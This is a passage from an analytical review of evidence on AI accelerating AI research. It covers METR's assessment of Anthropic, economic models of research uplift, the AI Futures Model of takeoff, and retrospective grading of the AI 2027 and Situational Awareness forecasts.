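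Kwa replied that wordiness can't explain the recent growth. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and then more than tripled by the second quarter of 2026. Newer models aren't three times as wordy as their predecessors. This answers the objection about wordiness well but is weaker on worthless code, because people write more of that as coding gets easier. Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5, counting only help with coding.

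Under a formula from Greenblatt, an uplift of 2.8 would make research 1.8 times as fast if experiment compute stayed the same, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.5. In July, Kwa thought the pace could double within the next year or so.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic then let METR examine its records. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic could decline requests for data and remove confidential information from the published report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

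The main measurement is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR included models that Anthropic never released, and recorded when each model became available to most employees. Release dates alone would miss the help a model can give in building its successor before customers see it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw the unreleased models' scores but didn't ask to test the models.

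METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the newer rate, the models gain about as much in one year as they previously did in two.

The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

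Most of the team concluded, partly from evidence it couldn't publish, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. These are tasks whose results a program or a language model can grade. They said a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them. The best models now get nearly everything right on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further gains harder to measure. Faster improvement on well-specified tasks also may not carry over to research judgement.

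The result was higher than many people expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, while Anthropic's own estimate six weeks earlier was at least 1.5.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace was 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's employees disagreed about the cause. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to code and now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

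AI was mostly speeding people up rather than replacing them. METR found that AI couldn't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Researchers told METR of early signs that it soon might. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

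### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, labour uplift must be much larger than two, and Cotra (2026) works out how much larger in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the removed evidence.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, so better algorithms must account for the whole acceleration in AI progress. If algorithms normally provide half of all progress, they must improve three times as fast to double the total, because their contribution must rise from half the original total to one and a half times it. If they normally provide two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubts about the size of the acceleration and how much of it AI caused.

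Better algorithms require both researchers and experiments. Cotra gives labour and experiment compute equal weight in a Cobb–Douglas formula and assumes that compute stays on its old trend. Under these assumptions, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Faster progress also uses up the easier discoveries sooner. At the old pace, hiring and new chips made up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Neither grows fast enough to do so at the new pace, so AI has to help more every month to keep progress from slowing. Cotra therefore estimates the present uplift at about 10, while stressing that it could be substantially more or less. An uplift of 10 would mean that each researcher gets ten days of work done in a day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

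Other weights for labour give very different answers. The table shows the uplift required before allowing for harder discoveries.

| Weight of labour in research | Algorithms improve 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, from the researchers polled for AI 2027 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.55, from Greenblatt | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5, from Cotra | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.33, from OpenAI's spending | 8 | 16 | 27 |

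The uncertainty in METR's estimate matters just as much. If algorithms normally provide half of progress, and labour and compute have equal weight, overall progress at 1.3 times the old pace requires an uplift of only 2.6 times, while progress at three times the old pace requires an uplift of 25 times.

Cotra notes that a tenfold uplift is close to what Anthropic's employees report. In informal emoji polls on Slack, their average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Employees may also have been estimating the speedup on the tasks they use AI for rather than on their whole job.

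The required uplift could rise well above 10 as discoveries get harder. Suppose research effort must normally triple each year to keep progress steady, roughly as fast as OpenAI's combined staff and computing power grew from 2022 to 2025. If algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast as usual for six months, the company gets nine months ahead of schedule. To keep up that pace, it then needs another 2.3-fold increase in effort beyond its usual growth. If labour and computing power have equal weights, labour has to rise fivefold to supply this, on top of the original 6.3-fold increase, for a total increase of more than 30-fold.

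An uplift of 30 is hard to believe when even the employees' polls gave 12. Perhaps the pace has less than doubled, or AI has been the main cause for only a few months. Experiment compute may also have grown faster than Cotra assumes.

### How much came from extra experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a sensible company would have increased its experiment compute. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so each chip used for experiments becomes more valuable. The company should therefore buy or reassign chips until experiment compute has grown as much as labour. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula:

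software progress = labour<sup>0.55</sup> × experiment compute<sup>0.45</sup>.

If AI doubles effective labour, software progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. Doubling experiment compute as well multiplies the speed by another 1.37, so progress is twice as fast overall. By this accounting, labour accounts for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to experiment compute, and leaves 20% unexplained.

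METR's report doesn't rule this out, because it excluded only training compute as a cause. Some of its interviews support it. One employee said people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see what worked, and another said ideas and compute, rather than code, now held them back.

Tadepalli considers several ways in which AI's share could still be 80%. Each additional chip might cost the company more as it diverts chips from training or serving customers. Under Greenblatt's formula, that cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling of experiment compute. If labour and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even if the cost rises fourfold. Anthropic might instead have been slow to reassign chips, but after a full year it would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment. Tadepalli finds that implausible because how to divide compute is a constant concern at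 the company.

These arguments concern what Anthropic should have done, and public data don't show what it did. Experiment compute was already growing before October 2025, so only growth beyond that trend can explain faster progress. Anthropic could probably afford such growth. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the company's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI. But tenfold was Anthropic's longer-term rate, so revenue alone gives no reason to think that compute growth sped up in late 2025.

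METR and Tadepalli may partly disagree about what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments only because AI had produced more ideas to test, then in one sense AI caused the whole increase. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted it this way. The distinction matters for a software feedback loop because the stock of chips in such a loop is fixed, so the company can't repeat the part of the increase that came from extra compute.

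Tadepalli's account would also change Cotra's calculation. If experiment compute rose as much as labour, an uplift of 2 to 3, rather than 4 to 9, would make algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast, before allowing for harder discoveries. The lower range is close to Kwa's estimate from code, though that estimate covered an earlier period.

### One large model, or a late switch to reasoning

Some sceptics attribute the jump to a single model. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, belonged to a new tier of models, reportedly larger than Anthropic's previous best. If it was an unusually large step in training compute, its scores would make the trend look steeper for a while, and the pace would fall back once compute returned to its usual path. Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone judging only by released models could reasonably see a single step up at Mythos and no lasting change in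 speed.

The unreleased models are evidence against this reading. Adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, and METR thought they made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump. METR also saw the company's training compute and was confident that it hadn't grown unusually fast. Outsiders can't check that, but one rough public guess puts Mythos close to the industry's long-term trend in training compute, though it could still have been above Anthropic's own trend.

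nostalgebraist raises an objection that is harder to answer in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun in 2024. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Neither company has sped up twice, so Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* supports the 2024 part of this account. It found that the best score from any company had grown about 90% faster since April 2024, and nobody credits AI coding agents for that speedup, since they were still poor then.

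The timing fits imperfectly, because Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the benefit would have to come from increasing reasoning training later in the year. METR's findings are compatible with this. It thought that causes other than AI were important in late 2025, and that an unusually slow period beforehand might make the acceleration look larger than it was. But it believes AI is now responsible for most of the higher pace. If a late switch to reasoning was the cause, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at the new rate. If the cause was AI's help with research, they should rise faster and faster as the models improve, unless discoveries become hard enough to cancel out the gain. One year of results is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

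### What the redactions leave unresolved

Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra says METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the present acceleration are also missing. The public can therefore examine the benchmark trend but not the argument about what caused it.

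Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Its independence also has limits, since it could lose future access by criticising a company's redactions. One member of the team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

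In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2, and one of its indicators implied 1.97. Anthropic said in that version that the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

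The estimates of algorithmic progress would replace the first step of Cotra's calculation with a measurement. A monthly record of experiment compute since early 2024 would test Tadepalli's claim by showing whether growth sped up when AI began to help more. METR planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety work and making its models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR reached any conclusion.

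## The AI Futures Model: one model for both date and speed

AI 2027 used separate forecasts for when a superhuman coder would arrive and for the takeoff that followed, so the first did not affect the second. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both with the AI Futures Model, a single simulation that runs from present-day AI to superintelligence. Davidson's 2023 model had also covered the whole period, but he never claimed that it described the time after full automation well.

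Each run of the simulation starts from inputs such as how fast a company's computing power grows and how quickly ideas get harder to find. The forecasters choose a range for each input, run the model many times with values from those ranges, and count how often each outcome occurs. Data support only some of the inputs, and the AI Futures Project calls the rest "intuitive guesses".

Kwa summarised the equations in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the version of the announcement posted on LessWrong. The central one is Jones's growth equation with research effort split in two:

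dA/dt = A<sup>1−β</sup> × T × X.

- A (software quality) and β (how quickly ideas get harder to find) mean the same as before. The model measures AI's ability by effective compute.
- X is experiment throughput, or how much experimenting the company gets done. It depends on coding labour and experiment compute.
- T is research taste, or how much the company learns from each experiment. A median human researcher has a taste of 1.

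Since T multiplies X, choosing experiments twice as well is worth as much as running twice as many.

### Automating coding

The model divides coding into many tasks. The share that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute increases. The forecasters fit this curve to their estimate of how much AI helps programmers now and to the effective compute needed for the Automated Coder milestone, at which AI could do every coding task.

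The December version used time horizons only to estimate how much effective compute that milestone would require. The forecasters worked out how METR's time horizons rise with effective compute, then extended the trend to the horizon they thought an Automated Coder would need. (The August 2026 version can use coding uplift or revenue instead.) Lifland's central estimate of the required horizon was about 125 years of human work. Kwa thought this far more than necessary, and one of the model's authors agreed. Kokotajlo wasn't sure whether one month would be enough or 100 years would be needed.

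More coding labour has a limited effect on research in the model. The model takes the square root of coding labour, so 100 times as much counts as 10 times. It then combines this with experiment compute as mild complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87. If the two have equal weight and compute stays fixed, 100 times the coding labour makes experimenting 2.9 times as fast, and 10,000 times makes it 6.7 times as fast. These figures are very uncertain. The forecasters' 90% range for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times.

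### Automating research taste

Research taste has no such limit until it approaches a maximum that is still far off. The model assumes that a top researcher, about one in a thousand, has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. A gain of that size is worth more than the hundredfold increase in coding labour.

AI's taste is on the same scale. Each tenfold increase in effective compute moves AI up by a fixed number of standard deviations, and each standard deviation multiplies its taste by about 1.5. When AI overtakes a human researcher, it replaces them in the company's average. This raises the average only slightly while AI is replacing the weakest researchers, but the effect grows quickly after that. AI becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher when it matches the best person.

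The model extends the same curve far beyond the human range. Its next milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher, is about nine standard deviations above the median, which gives it roughly 50 times the median researcher's taste. Kwa had no idea whether such an AI would find ideas that much better. The authors had checked the curve's shape with a survey of 12 people, but only within the human range, and advised taking the results "with a huge grain of salt".

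Another commenter argued that researchers acquire taste by seeing how experiments turn out, and that it goes out of date as the field moves into new territory, so it isn't a general ability that simply grows with effective compute. If so, a shortage of chips would limit taste as well as experiments, and the model would overstate how much taste can compensate for the shortage.

To estimate how fast AI's research taste improves, the forecasters used how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. More direct evidence began to appear in 2026. Lifland and colleagues report preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research judgement on questions with checkable answers. AI would be expected to learn this kind of judgement first, so the result is weaker evidence of its ability to choose a research direction.

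### The intelligence explosion

After AI has taken over all the research, further improvements in coding matter less and less because chips limit the number of experiments. To see whether the loop can still accelerate, the AI Futures Project asks what would happen if only taste improved. Suppose each doubling of effective compute raises taste by m doublings. The loop accelerates if m is greater than β, and each doubling of research speed takes

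2<sup>β/m − 1</sup>

times as long as the one before. In the median case, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last and the loop fades. In AI 2027's model, each took only about 70% as long. If the first doubling took four months, eight doublings would take five and a half years at the new model's median and about a year at AI 2027's rate.

The median is close to the threshold, though, and doublings get faster in 38% of runs. Small changes to the guesses about taste would move the median across it. In August 2026, Lifland raised his estimates of how fast AI's taste improves and how far top researchers exceed the median researcher. With β unchanged, each doubling would take about 7% longer than the last under his new figures, and about 10% less time under Kokotajlo's. Their disagreement about whether the loop accelerates comes largely from their estimates of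 how fast taste improves, which Lifland puts at 2.3 and Kokotajlo at 3.

Takeoff can still be fast when the feedback loop fades, because the company in the model can keep adding chips. Many runs reach superintelligence quickly even though improvements in research taste alone couldn't sustain the acceleration.

| Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's own forecast |
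|---|---|---|
| Chance of less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Chance of less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |
| Median | 5 years | 2 years |

Lifland's forecast was faster than the model's mainly because the model leaves out AI's contribution to chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He also expected companies with abundant AI labour to move into research that needs less computing power. His two-year median therefore depended heavily on judgements made outside the model. Kokotajlo's median was a year and a half, but he trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on dates. He expected 2026 to bring little evidence that would settle the matter, since the main dispute was about how to model takeoff.

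The December version made the fastest takeoffs too likely because it let a company benefit from new algorithms immediately, without training a new model. Lifland and colleagues added training runs to the August version, which made takeoff somewhat slower. Co-author Brendan Halstead suspected that the model might lack other steps that have to happen in order, and gave a 25% chance that such steps would prevent a takeoff shorter than six months.

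### Why an early date goes with a fast takeoff

The same feedback operates before and after AI automates coding. Suppose a company is six years of ordinary progress away from an Automated Coder. It gets there in five years if partial automation makes progress 1.2 times as fast on average, and in three if progress is twice as fast. An AI that helps that much before it can fully automate coding will probably also drive a faster takeoff afterwards.

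A measurement of today's speed-up therefore changes both forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration they inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, November 2026). The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher then became February 2027.

The forecasters also assumed that if AI's coding improves quickly, its research taste probably does too. This is reasonable, since one general improvement in AI could raise both, but it builds in part of the link between early dates and fast takeoffs, so the model's output isn't independent evidence for that link. The assumption helps explain why steep accelerations are about twice as common in the runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027.

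Growth in computing power is another reason. Spending on chips can't keep rising at its present rate, so an AI that arrives early takes off while its company's stock of chips is still growing fast. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Kwa, assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, about twofold in 2030 and more slowly each year after that. Its figures from 2030 on approximate those in the AI Futures Model. At these rates, a company's stock of chips would grow nearly sevenfold in the first two years of a takeoff that began in 2027, but only about threefold if the takeoff began in 2040.

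Kwa noticed that takeoff in the AI Futures Model lasted 2.7 years if each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last, but more than four years if doublings didn't speed up. This was puzzling because time horizons aren't supposed to matter once AI has automated coding. The Automated Coder also arrives later if doublings don't speed up, so one of the authors delayed it in several different ways to test whether the later date caused the slower takeoff.

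| Inputs changed | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each horizon doubling takes only 1% less time than the last | January 2040 | March 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| First horizon doubling takes 9.5 months | December 2039 | February 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Highest required horizon, 6 months for the first doubling, 5% less for each one after | August 2040 | November 2044 | 4 years 3 months |

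Takeoff took almost exactly the same time in each case, as expected if the arrival date is what matters. The author concluded that slower growth in chips was probably the main cause, but noted that a higher requirement for automating coding also changes how efficient AI coders are when takeoff begins.

### Where the link breaks

The date of the Automated Coder and the speed of takeoff depend most on different inputs. Kwa found that changing how much faster each time-horizon doubling is than the last could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. The length of takeoff depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves. Someone who thinks coding is easy to practise and score but research judgement is not could therefore expect an early Automated Coder followed by a slow takeoff.

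The model may underestimate how likely this combination is. It separately estimates how much research taste AI will have when it automates coding, and doesn't lower that estimate if coding turns out to be easy. But if companies automate coding early by training on millions of programming exercises, their models might be better than expected at coding and no better than expected at choosing experiments. This is a real possibility because AI in 2026 is competent at engineering but weaker at open-ended research.

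A late arrival might also lead to a fast takeoff. More chips would exist by then, and Kokotajlo points out that the first methods to reach human level would probably waste much of their computing power, so AI could improve quickly by using the same chips better. The model includes the extra chips but not the possibility that late methods would be unusually wasteful.

Automating chip production would also shorten the slow takeoffs that the model associates with late dates. Halstead thinks it would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. Waiting for training runs would lengthen the very fast takeoffs. With both effects, takeoff speed would depend less on the date than it does in the December model.

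Even in Lifland's own forecasts, the link between date and speed is far from perfect. He told AXRP that his median dates for the Automated Coder and TED-AI were about three years apart, although his median time between them was only about 1.25 years. If a later Automated Coder always meant a longer takeoff, those two figures would be equal. The difference means he gives substantial weight to an early Automated Coder followed by a slow takeoff, or a late one followed by a fast takeoff.

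### Why the dates moved later

With every input set to Lifland's median, the simpler of AI 2027's two timeline models predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model predicted December 2031, almost five years later. The AI Futures Project attributed the difference to four sets of changes.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it reaches superhuman coding | 2 years |
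| New estimates of inputs, mainly those for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute counts as an input to research | 1 year |

The largest delay came partly from correcting the old model's mistake about diminishing returns. The old model also assigned generous research speed-ups to AI that was only partway to superhuman coding. An AI halfway there, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, got half of the eventual speed-up on a logarithmic scale. For example, if present AI makes research 1.1 times as fast and a superhuman coder would make it 5 times as fast, the halfway AI would make it about 2.3 times as fast. The new model gives much lower intermediate speed-ups. About half of that reduction came from fixing a bug, and the rest from choosing a less optimistic rule.

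New evidence about AI contributed less to the delay than these modelling changes did. The main new evidence was that 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than Lifland expected, which accounts for 0.6 years of the delay. The forecast was therefore sensitive to modelling errors that nobody could have found by watching AI's progress.

The forecast takeoff also became slower, mainly because the forecasters now expected AI's research taste to improve more slowly. The new model still gave a 38% chance that going from superhuman coder to superintelligence would take no longer than AI 2027's median. It also made very slow takeoffs less likely, because a company could keep buying chips even if its software feedback loop weakened.

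### A model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and Kwa found it very complex. In February 2026, he wrote a version with eight in about 15 hours, to see which results would survive. It leaves out time horizons and doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill:

dA/dt = A<sup>1−β</sup> × [L/(1 − f)]<sup>α</sup> × C<sup>ζ</sup>.

L is the human research staff, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so if AI can do 90% of all tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as many people. The exponents α and ζ (zeta) set how much research speeds up with more labour and more compute.

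The share f follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute rises. Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of tasks in January 2026, and that going from 50% to 73% would take between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. He chose these ranges by consulting other models and asking people, so they are educated guesses too.

Kwa made several assumptions that slow the model's predicted progress: AI never automates all research, doing more of the automated tasks can't make up for a shortage of the others, and time horizons don't grow superexponentially. One other assumption, that unlimited compute could produce unlimited progress, speeds it up. The median date at which AI can do over 99% of AI research and development was late 2032, though the note also gives mid-2032. In most runs, companies produced 300 to 3,000 times as much research by 2035 as at the start of 2026.

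The result doesn't depend on a strong software feedback loop. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.2 and ζ is about 0.7. Going from today's partial automation to 99% gives each remaining task about 60 times as much labour, but this makes research only about 2.4 times as fast. By 2032, computing power has grown more than a hundredfold, which makes research at least 25 times as fast. In this model, software improves mostly because companies have more chips for experiments. If the supply of chips stopped growing, Kwa's median date would no longer apply.

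The comparison between the two models doesn't fully support the conclusion in METR's note that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. Kwa based his model on the AI Futures Model, and both use Jones's equation and an S-shaped automation curve, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Kwa's simpler model also never produces a Superhuman AI Researcher, because people always keep some of the work. If the last 1% of tasks includes deciding what to study, getting from 99% to 100% automation could take years.

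The comparison shows that near-complete automation in the early 2030s doesn't require superhuman taste or superexponential time horizons. It does require computing power to keep growing fast for several more years and the automation curve to keep its shape as AI reaches harder tasks. In Kwa's tests, the date depended most on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much more capable AI must become to automate each further share of the work. The relative importance of labour and compute hardly mattered because both were growing so fast.

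A takeoff within months depends much more on the details. Kwa says that his model does not predict the time from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence, and that takeoff could be faster than the model implies if superhuman taste makes research orders of magnitude more efficient. Most of the fastest takeoffs in the AI Futures Model depend on that gain in efficiency. Kwa wanted to test his model on earlier years, but AI had automated too little research before 2025 for such a test to be useful.

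## How the 2027 forecasts have been scored and revised

*AI 2027* makes too many claims for anyone to score it as simply right or wrong. Lifland told AXRP that the authors tried to write what they thought most likely on the big questions, but had to fill in details they knew were improbable. He recalled giving odds of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs in the story acquire. Even ten independent claims, each 80% likely to be right, have only an 11% chance of all being right.

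For each numerical claim in AI 2027, the AI Futures Project calculates a pace multiplier, which is 1 if the number has changed as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 if it has changed half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, it reaches $500 billion two months later, in June. It actually took six months, until October, so its value grew at about a third of the predicted pace. Descriptive claims have no multiplier, so a grader has to judge how well they fit what happened.

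### The authors' own grades

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that the quantities they graded had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75% as more data came in.

The result depends on the averaging method. Of the 15 numerical predictions, seven concern computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Averaging within each category first, so that computing power counts only once, gives 58–66%. The authors preferred the second method because they are much less certain about how capable AI will be with a given amount of computing power than about how much companies will have. That method also gave them the lower score, which counts in favour of their honesty.

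| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year | OpenAI earned about $20 billion |
| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | A lead of 0–2 months |
| AI agents are impressive but unreliable, and personal assistants struggle to find users | Broadly right |

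The authors had a lot of discretion in grading their time horizon forecast. METR's 80% time horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace on the graph the authors originally shared. That graph contained an error, and growth was 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of their model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. It is reasonable to compare reality with the model's actual predictions, but the authors chose that run after publication, and their choice changed the result from well below the predicted pace to slightly above it.

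The forecasters also estimated both the predicted and the actual effect of AI on the speed of research. They had since lowered their estimate for early 2025, so their estimate for the end of the year was only about as high as their original figure for the start of the scenario. The blog Second Thoughts noted that this speed-up was just 17% of what they had predicted, and that the 65% came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. A reply noted that company revenue, which does reflect practical usefulness, had since overtaken the scenario's forecast. Revenue is good evidence of usefulness in general, but customers can pay for AI that contributes little to AI research.

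In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated overall progress at 70–90% of the forecast pace. They had removed the old benchmark predictions, including the miss on SWE-bench, which would raise the grade. They had also removed the old predictions about computing power, and because most of those had done well, this would probably lower the grade. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the improvement came from faster progress.

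Outside checks give similar results. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that everything the scenario had predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September. So soon after publication, a one-month delay means progress was at about 80% of the predicted pace. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, ranked AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts of the past 18 months. The scenario underestimated revenue, with its leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

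The political predictions did worse. In the mid-2026 part of the story, China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a national priority, and Lifland and colleagues saw no sign of either. They called their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest error because the survey they had chosen showed no increase, though they suspected the survey was a poor measure. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, found the same pattern in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, where the technical forecasts held up and most of the political and cultural ones did not. Some of AI 2027's most important claims can't be graded yet, and a reader of the February post remarked that nobody can show that a model is "aligned" until something goes wrong.

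The authors use the grade to adjust the dates in the rest of the story. In the original scenario, takeoff begins about 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65% of the pace, those become 32 and 51 months, which puts takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The method assumes that a scenario that was too fast in its first year will stay too fast by about the same proportion.

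### Situational Awareness

Most of the dated predictions in *Situational Awareness* come due at the end of 2027, but several can already be compared with events.

| Prediction | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI outpaces many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | True in mathematics and much of coding, doubtful for long, open-ended work |
| The largest training runs grow about threefold a year | Probably behind in 2025, perhaps back on trend in 2026 |
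| Algorithms become about three times as efficient each year | About right, or too low |
| A computing cluster costs tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2027 | Not yet due, but plausible |
| One big technology company earns $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic together reached this in July |
| AI engineers make research 1.5 to 2 times as fast in 2026–27 | METR's assessment implies about 1.7 times at Anthropic |

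Aschenbrenner's forecast about models was most accurate for tasks where a program can check the answers. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open mathematics problems, which is far beyond what most graduates can do. But Aschenbrenner also expected AI to work like a remote colleague, and the agents that failed at open-ended research in 2026 were not yet reliable enough for that.

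Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that in the year after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, no company trained a model with substantially more computing power. If so, the field missed about half an order of magnitude of the two orders of magnitude of growth that Aschenbrenner expected by the end of 2027. They were very unsure, since companies rarely publish these figures, and Claude Mythos Preview may have made up the difference.

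Aschenbrenner's assumption about algorithmic progress was better than those of earlier forecasters. In a passage quoted by a reader under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander blames the late dates in Cotra's 2020 report mainly on its assumption that algorithms improve by 30% a year, when the real figure was 200%. A 200% improvement is a threefold gain, almost exactly the trend Aschenbrenner extended. Alexander also credits Cotra and Davidson with roughly foreseeing the enormous construction of data centres, which Aschenbrenner's spending forecast relied on too.

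Aschenbrenner simply extended OpenAI's early growth to forecast revenue, and he had companies like Google and Microsoft in mind. The combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic leaves out AI revenue at companies like Google and Microsoft, so it only suggests that his forecast was on the right scale. None of these results settles his main prediction, that AI will be able to do an AI researcher's job by the end of 2027.

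### How the medians moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. The table lists the milestones separately because an Automated Coder (AC) should arrive before a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which should arrive before Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). The 2025 entries are their forecasts for AGI, by which they mean roughly TED-AI.

| Milestone | Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons for the change |
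|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED-AI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Starting point |
| TED-AI | July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo broadly agreed with Greenblatt's view of recent progress; Lifland corrected the timelines model and considered evidence that AI slowed programmers down |
| TED-AI | November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo saw slower progress than in AI 2027; Lifland had early results from the AI Futures Model |
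| TED-AI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Little change |
| TED-AI | April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding |
| AC | January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Starting point |
| AC | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Time horizons doubled faster; Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an AC needed from three years to one |
| AC | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on coding uplift and revenue |
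| SAR | August 2026 | About the end of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's | Starting point |
| SAR | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

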